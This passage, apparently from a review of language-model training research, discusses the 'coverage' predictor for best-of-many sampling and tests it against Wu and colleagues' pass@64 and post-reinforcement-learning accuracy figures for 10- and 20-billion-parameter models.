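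*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes a different predictor of success, coverage, which is the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. It proves that coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as picking the best of many samples to work. This could reconcile some of the conflicting results, because a change in entropy can move probability towards good responses or away from them.

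Wu and colleagues' figures allow only a rough test of this idea. After mid-training, the chance of a correct answer in mathematics within 64 attempts ranged only from 54.90% to 55.67% across the five 10-billion-parameter models. The model trained with cross-entropy had the highest chance but the lowest single-answer accuracy after reinforcement learning. At 20 billion parameters, the model trained with the top-100 bonus had the highest chance, 67.07% against 63.05% for cross-entropy, but scored 0.7 points lower than cross-entropy after reinforcement learning.
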